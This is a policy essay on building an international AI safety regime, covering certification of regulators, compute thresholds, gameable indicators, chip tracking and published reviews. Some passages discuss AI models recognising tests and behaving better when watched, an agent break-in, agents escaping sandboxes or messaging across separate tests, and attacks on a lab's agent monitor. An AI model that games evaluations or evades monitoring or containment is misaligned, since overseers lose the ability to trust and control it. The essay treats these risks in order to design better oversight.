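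AI also changes faster than the subjects of most international reviews. Iraq's electromagnetic separation method dated from the 1940s, and even FATF's shortened round of evaluations takes six years. Anthropic described four versions of its framework for complying with AI laws in about eight months. An accurate review of a developer could be out of date before the next review begins.

In AI safety, as with money laundering, activity is easier to count than harm prevented. But money laundering happens all the time, so assessors have many cases to examine, whereas the worst AI accidents may be rare. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent a year, there would be about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that safety rules were working. Smaller incidents happen more often and can reveal weaknesses earlier,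 but outsiders may never hear of those that stay inside a company.

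## Design features for an international AI safety regime

No state has yet agreed to let international inspectors examine its frontier AI, but researchers and the head of one leading company have suggested who could do it. Their proposals differ mainly in whether inspectors would check governments, companies, models or computer chips.

### What the main proposals would check

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international organisation would certify states, much as the United Nations' aviation agency audits how well they oversee their airlines. A state would need the required laws and the capacity to enforce them, and would probably also have to show results, as in FATF's effectiveness ratings. In one version, the state's regulator would license the training and release of models above a computing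 threshold, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency that would monitor national rules and, in time, inspect data centres. Under a separate agreement, only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the best chips. Many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, while each item that nuclear suppliers restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield warns that the case for the scheme would be much weaker if developers no longer needed ever more computing power to make the best models.

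*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a conditional treaty that would apply only above a set amount of computing, counted in arithmetic operations. Auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management, and a network of national safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The thresholds in the proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000, so governments that agree on the treaty's text could still disagree about whom it covers.

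Any of these bodies could use hardware-based verification tools. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 of them for readiness. Some, such as checks of cloud companies' billing records, work today but depend on cooperation. The tools that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as chips that securely count their own calculations, are the least mature.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole field. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The government could also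 block training or releases.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. A high threshold would exempt most startups, but also small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's plan is for one country, but an international body could use the evaluators' findings.

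### Separate ratings for law and results

Suppose a country called Arvenia has two frontier developers, a full AI statute and an institute with a staff of six. Reviewers find that the statute meets 19 of 20 legal requirements. They then look at five results.

| Result | What reviewers find in Arvenia | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator knows about large training runs | Cloud companies' records show three in the past year; the institute knew of one | Low |
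| Independent testers examine the most capable models | They have tested none | Low |
| Serious incidents reach the regulator quickly | The one known incident took 41 days; the legal limit is three | Low |
| Developers act on what testers find | There are no findings to act on | Low |
| The regulator shares information with its counterparts abroad | Staff exchange warnings with two other institutes every month | Substantial |

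Arvenia scores 95 percent on law and 20 percent on results. If the reviewers had given a single grade that counted all 25 items equally, Arvenia would have scored 80 percent and looked well run. The two grades show that it has finished drafting its law and now needs testers. FATF's separate grades for law and results exposed a similar gap in Austria.

Six people are too few for two developers, but they could still do some useful work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

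Results are harder to judge than statutes, and governments will argue about whether their results are "moderate" or "substantial". The ratings would also be unfair to some countries unless they were adjusted for risk. If Arvenia had no developers, reviewers should not fault it for having tested no models, but should ask how it handles incidents involving foreign ones.

### Result indicators and how to game them

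Reviewers would need evidence that they can compare from year to year. The table lists five suggested indicators, along with the easiest way to improve each one without making anyone safer.

| Indicator | How to game it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an incident to the report | Start the clock when managers confirm the incident, or call it minor | Count from the first alert in the company's logs |
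| Share of large training runs that the regulator knew about beforehand | Split a run to stay below the threshold, or count only declared runs | Estimate the total from chip, cloud and power records |
| Releases that a developer delayed or changed after testing | Announce an unrealistically early date, or save a small fix for after the test | Record the plan and the model's fingerprint before testing |
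| Share of serious findings fixed on time | Ask testers to write up easy problems | Let testers set the severity and check the fix |
| Share of inspectors' trial reports that the regulator handles correctly | Learn to recognise the trials | Vary them and keep them rare |

The second indicator depends heavily on how many training runs are counted in the total. A regulator that knows of nine training runs and counts only those will report 100 percent. If a search turns up three more, the true figure is 75 percent. A government that looks hard for hidden runs may therefore score worse than one that doesn't look, unless independent inspectors estimate the total.

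A changed release is ambiguous too. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. Reviewers would need the original schedule and the reasons for the change before they counted this as a result of testing, because releases are also delayed for ordinary reasons. If no developer ever changes a release, either the models are safe or the tests are too weak to find anything, and reviewers can tell which only by reading the test reports.

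For this reason, a regime should not combine the indicators into a score. They are better used to prompt questions, as a low count of bribery cases can.

### Unannounced tests of regulators

Researchers learned more about company-formation firms by posing as customers than FATF's assessors had learned by reading laws and conducting interviews. An AI inspector could test a regulator in a similar way. With a developer's help, she could send the regulator a false incident report containing one alarming detail and time how long it took to call. She could file a training-run notice that lacked its security section. She could also try to rent several thousand chips from a cloud company without identifying herself, to test whether the regulator had made such companies check their customers.

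Governments would have to consent to the method in advance, though not to each test. The main drawback is that a six-person institute might neglect a real emergency to respond to an invented one, so inspectors would have to keep the tests rare and reveal each one within hours.

The small number of frontier developers is a bigger problem. A regulator may know every safety manager in the country and could expose the trial with one phone call. Cloud companies and whistleblower hotlines would be easier to test because they deal with many more strangers. Any such trial mostly measures the first response, as the shell-company emails did, and can't show whether a regulator would stand up to a powerful company six months into a dispute.

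### Searching for undeclared training

Inspectors in Iraq checked only what Iraq had declared, and an AI regime that relied only on developers' reports would repeat that mistake. Ansari notes that the European, American and British rules all relied on developers to report how much computing power they used, with no independent way to check the figures.

Inspectors could start with advanced chips. Belfield suggests giving each one a unique number, recording its owner and auditing a random sample. If the records list 20,000 chips at a data centre and inspectors find 14,000, the owner has to explain where the rest went.

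They could also look at how customers use the chips. In cooperative conditions, software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. False alarms would limit its usefulness where AI training is rare. Suppose a country's data centres run 1,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which are AI training. Software that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job would catch 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 of the other 980 jobs, so only 28 percent of the flagged jobs would be AI training. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when a developer disguises the job.

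Power use and heat can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Secure counters on the chips could make that distinction, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. Ansari argues that such devices don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves a trace, which is how nuclear inspectors use seals.

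People may be the best source of information about hidden work. A defector described Iraq's secret enrichment method, and exiles revealed Natanz. A large training run needs many engineers, and a regime could give them a confidential channel to the international body, protection from dismissal and help with moving abroad. Some tips would be based on rumours or grudges, and others would be planted by rival governments. Inspectors would therefore need the right to visit sites to check the claims, as they have under the nuclear Additional Protocol.

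Even a good search would miss a lot. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in about eight months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for five data centres of the size that Trager and colleagues would license. Gomes also points out that removing the safeguards from a downloadable model takes very little computing. A search for large training runs would not find someone doing that on a few machines.

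### Professional inspectors beside peers

Officials from other governments can put pressure on a minister because they will meet again and may need each other's votes, but few of them can tell whether a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a company tests a model, would contain the model. A permanent technical staff could gather the evidence, and the officials could then debate what it means and agree on what the minister's government must do. The OECD's reviewers already work with a secretariat, though its staff don't inspect companies.

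Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refused a request would have to give its reasons. They also want evaluators to stay permanently, because a company's systems change too fast for occasional visits to be enough.

The first attempts fell well short of that. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and there were so many records that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but said that it did not meet the pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access that employees have. A reviewer who checked only whether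 OpenAI had outside evaluators would have missed this gap in access.

The strongest objection to international inspection is that inspectors learn secrets. Trager and colleagues say that some states probably used the IAEA to acquire nuclear technology, and that a few pages of notes on how to train a model could be worth billions to a rival. They therefore propose that each government inspect its own firms and that the international body judge only the governments. This would protect the secrets, but the body would depend on the state under review for its evidence, as in the United Nations' corruption reviews. As a compromise, international inspectors could watch a national team at work and choose which tests it repeats, without taking any records away.

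National inspectors can also lose their independence. The American government's AI testing centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). International reviewers should ask who can overrule a national institute's findings, and whether anyone has.

### Automatic reporting

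Tax authorities made their biggest gains once banks had to send them data every year without waiting for a request. AI developers could similarly report every training run above the threshold, every serious incident and every new use of a model inside the company, on a fixed form and schedule.

The regulator would need a second source to check these reports, as tax offices have in banks. A cloud company could report how much computing it sold to each large customer, and the regulator could compare that with the customer's own report. This wouldn't work for developers that own their data centres, as several of the largest do. Chip makers' sales records would then be the closest substitute. Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor learns nothing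 about the work itself.

Companies would rightly object that a central store of such data would be a target for spies. The international body could hold totals and leave the details with national regulators, but then people abroad would find it harder to spot a false entry. Fixed forms also go out of date. A form from 2024 would probably have had no box for AI agents that pass messages to each other across supposedly separate tests.

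### Ratings that lapse

FATF's favourable legal rating for the American company register stayed in place for about 21 months after the Treasury stopped enforcing the duty to report. An AI regime could suspend a rating as soon as a government repealed or stopped applying the law it was based on. Members would have to report such changes within days, and any other member or outside group could report changes that a government had not disclosed.

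AI needs a further trigger, because a regulator may be able to oversee this year's models but not next year's. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a model with an auditor and then use the model only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The rule would apply to a model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Similarly, a country's rating for testing could lapse when one of its developers builds such a model, and return when the regulator shows that it can test the model.

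Someone has to decide whether a model is "substantially more capable." The developer will know first and has a reason to deny it, so annawang proposes a penalty for companies that turn out to be wrong. A mandatory wait could also backfire if developers had to stop training the model during it, because they would then have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Frequent lapses would also be a burden. If leading developers made such a jump three times a year, reviewers could never finish one assessment before the next began, and people would learn to ignore the warnings. Letting only the testing and containment ratings lapse, and marking them "out of date" instead of "failed", would help.

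### Consequences that also bind powerful members

After a bad review, the body could first give the government a private deadline to comply. If the government missed it, the body could issue a public warning, then suspend the country's vote, and finally restrict its trade in chips and AI products. Smaller penalties are more credible at the start, since few governments would cut off a major trading partner over a late report.

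To make the last step more likely, Trager and colleagues propose that a state could get its own certificate only by writing the trade restrictions into its law. Members normally have to act together to punish a violator. Under this rule, the punishment would happen unless they acted together to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left, others might follow, and the arrangement could collapse.

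FATF's grey-list thresholds can miss a rich country with one serious gap, and in AI a single gap could be catastrophic. An AI safety regime could therefore name a few failures that would each be enough to put a country on its list, such as having no authority that can stop a dangerous training run.

These measures would still be hard to enforce against the United States or China. The concentrated supply of chips gives leverage mostly to the countries where the chip companies are based, and those countries can't be pressured with their own export bans. The best way to put pressure on American developers is probably to threaten their access to foreign customers, as the EU's AI Act already does. Penalties could therefore fall on the company as well as the state.

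Domestic courts can add pressure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm they carelessly cause. If lawmakers accept this, a company that complied only on paper could still lose in court. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and no damages would be large enough to compensate for the worst accidents.

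### Help for weak regulators

Most countries could not hire a team able to test a frontier model. Trager and colleagues propose letting a state ask the international body to monitor its firms, while the state keeps the power to punish them. Aviation has a precedent. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, the UN aviation agency arranged for experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train the country's regulators.

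Help of this kind would cost little compared with an accident, and it would make it harder for governments to blame noncompliance on a lack of capacity. But the body would then be certifying countries partly on the basis of its own work, so a separate team should do the rating. Members would also need to watch for governments that accept help every year and never hire their own staff.

Rich countries also lack the capacity to assess AI systems. A proposed framework for frontier AI relies on tests, measures and certified assessors that do not yet exist, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If a law demands audits before anyone can do them properly, companies will buy whatever audits are available. A regime could avoid this by having each duty start once enough qualified assessors are available, or on a fixed final date if that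 comes first, so that nobody can postpone it forever.

### Published reports

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company being evaluated could remove sensitive details, but the evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether the removed details mattered to the conclusions. An international body could apply the same rule to governments.

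Some findings should stay secret for a time. A report that explains how an agent could escape from a company's test environment would help people or other agents use the same method. Officials may also speak less frankly if they expect their words to be published. The body could publish its ratings and reasons at once and release the technical details after the company had fixed the problem, with a deadline that the company could not extend by itself.

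Publishing a report would not stop governments from quoting only the half they liked, as the US Treasury did in 2026, but it would let everyone else check what they left out.

### Models that recognise a test

A bank won't behave better when a researcher emails it unless someone there guesses that the email is a test. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. Its engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model can learn to tell tests from ordinary work without anyone intending it.

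Developers look for this by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the task may be a test. The 2026 system cards, which companies publish alongside new models, describe the problem as common and in some ways growing. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects some of their figures. In one comparison, models were less likely than before to mention unprompted that they were being tested, but much more likely to recognise the test when asked afterwards. Searching the reasoning alone would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

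Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that a model which can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while a model which can do it is not necessarily dangerous. The first claim assumes that the model is trying. If it recognises the test and holds back, regulators can learn little from a low score. A bad result is still informative, so regulators should treat dangerous behaviour in a test as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence.

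Inspectors have some ways around the problem. They can examine records of what models did in real work, where there was no test to recognise, and they can test early versions during training as well as the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it. Inspectors can also check whether containment would hold if the model tried to escape, because a blocked network port stays blocked however the model behaves during the inspection.

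None of these methods is complete. Records of real work contain customers' private data and may not include rare kinds of misbehaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An international body should therefore certify that a government is testing competently but never that a model is safe.

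### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that the states that matter would ever let inspectors in. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) predicts that monitoring compliance across major geopolitical divides will be very difficult, and asks what would persuade states to join at all. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by requiring little of the five states that already had the bomb. A similar bargain for AI would exempt the two countries where most of the danger is.

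Governments might instead sign an easier agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain wants a deal during its G20 presidency in 2027. Two months earlier, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration to the same effect, as Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Almost any government could endorse the principle without changing what it does. The proposed agreement would also call for incident reports and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). How much the agreement achieves will depend on who does the checks and what they are allowed to see.

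The refusal to accept inspection may not be permanent or total. The United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents, so they accept that each needs to know something about the other's accidents. Automatic incident reports and published national reviews would extend this exchange without requiring foreign inspections of laboratories. Searches for hidden training would probably have to wait until both governments feared an unchecked rival more than inspection, and by then there might be little time to build the tools needed for those searches.

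The other objection is that governments learn to pass any test, including tests of results, as last-minute risk assessments for FATF reviews suggest. An AI institute could test one model a year, choose one that is easy to test, and publish a polished report that the developer ignores.

Reviewers can make this harder by choosing the evidence themselves. If a regulator has handled 40 incidents, reviewers should draw five at random instead of accepting the five that reflect best on the government. They should also change some of the questions each time and take evidence from people outside the government, as FATF's assessors are about to do in Britain. This makes reviews slower and harder to compare between countries. Governments will also complain that they can't prepare, but a review is measuring the wrong thing if a ministry can prepare for it without changing how it oversees AI.

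Sceptics can still argue that a falsely reassuring certificate is worse than none. That risk is greatest at the start, when the tests are weakest and a new organisation most wants members. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states could begin and admit others later. This group could withhold its first certificates until it had tried its methods on its own members and published the failures.
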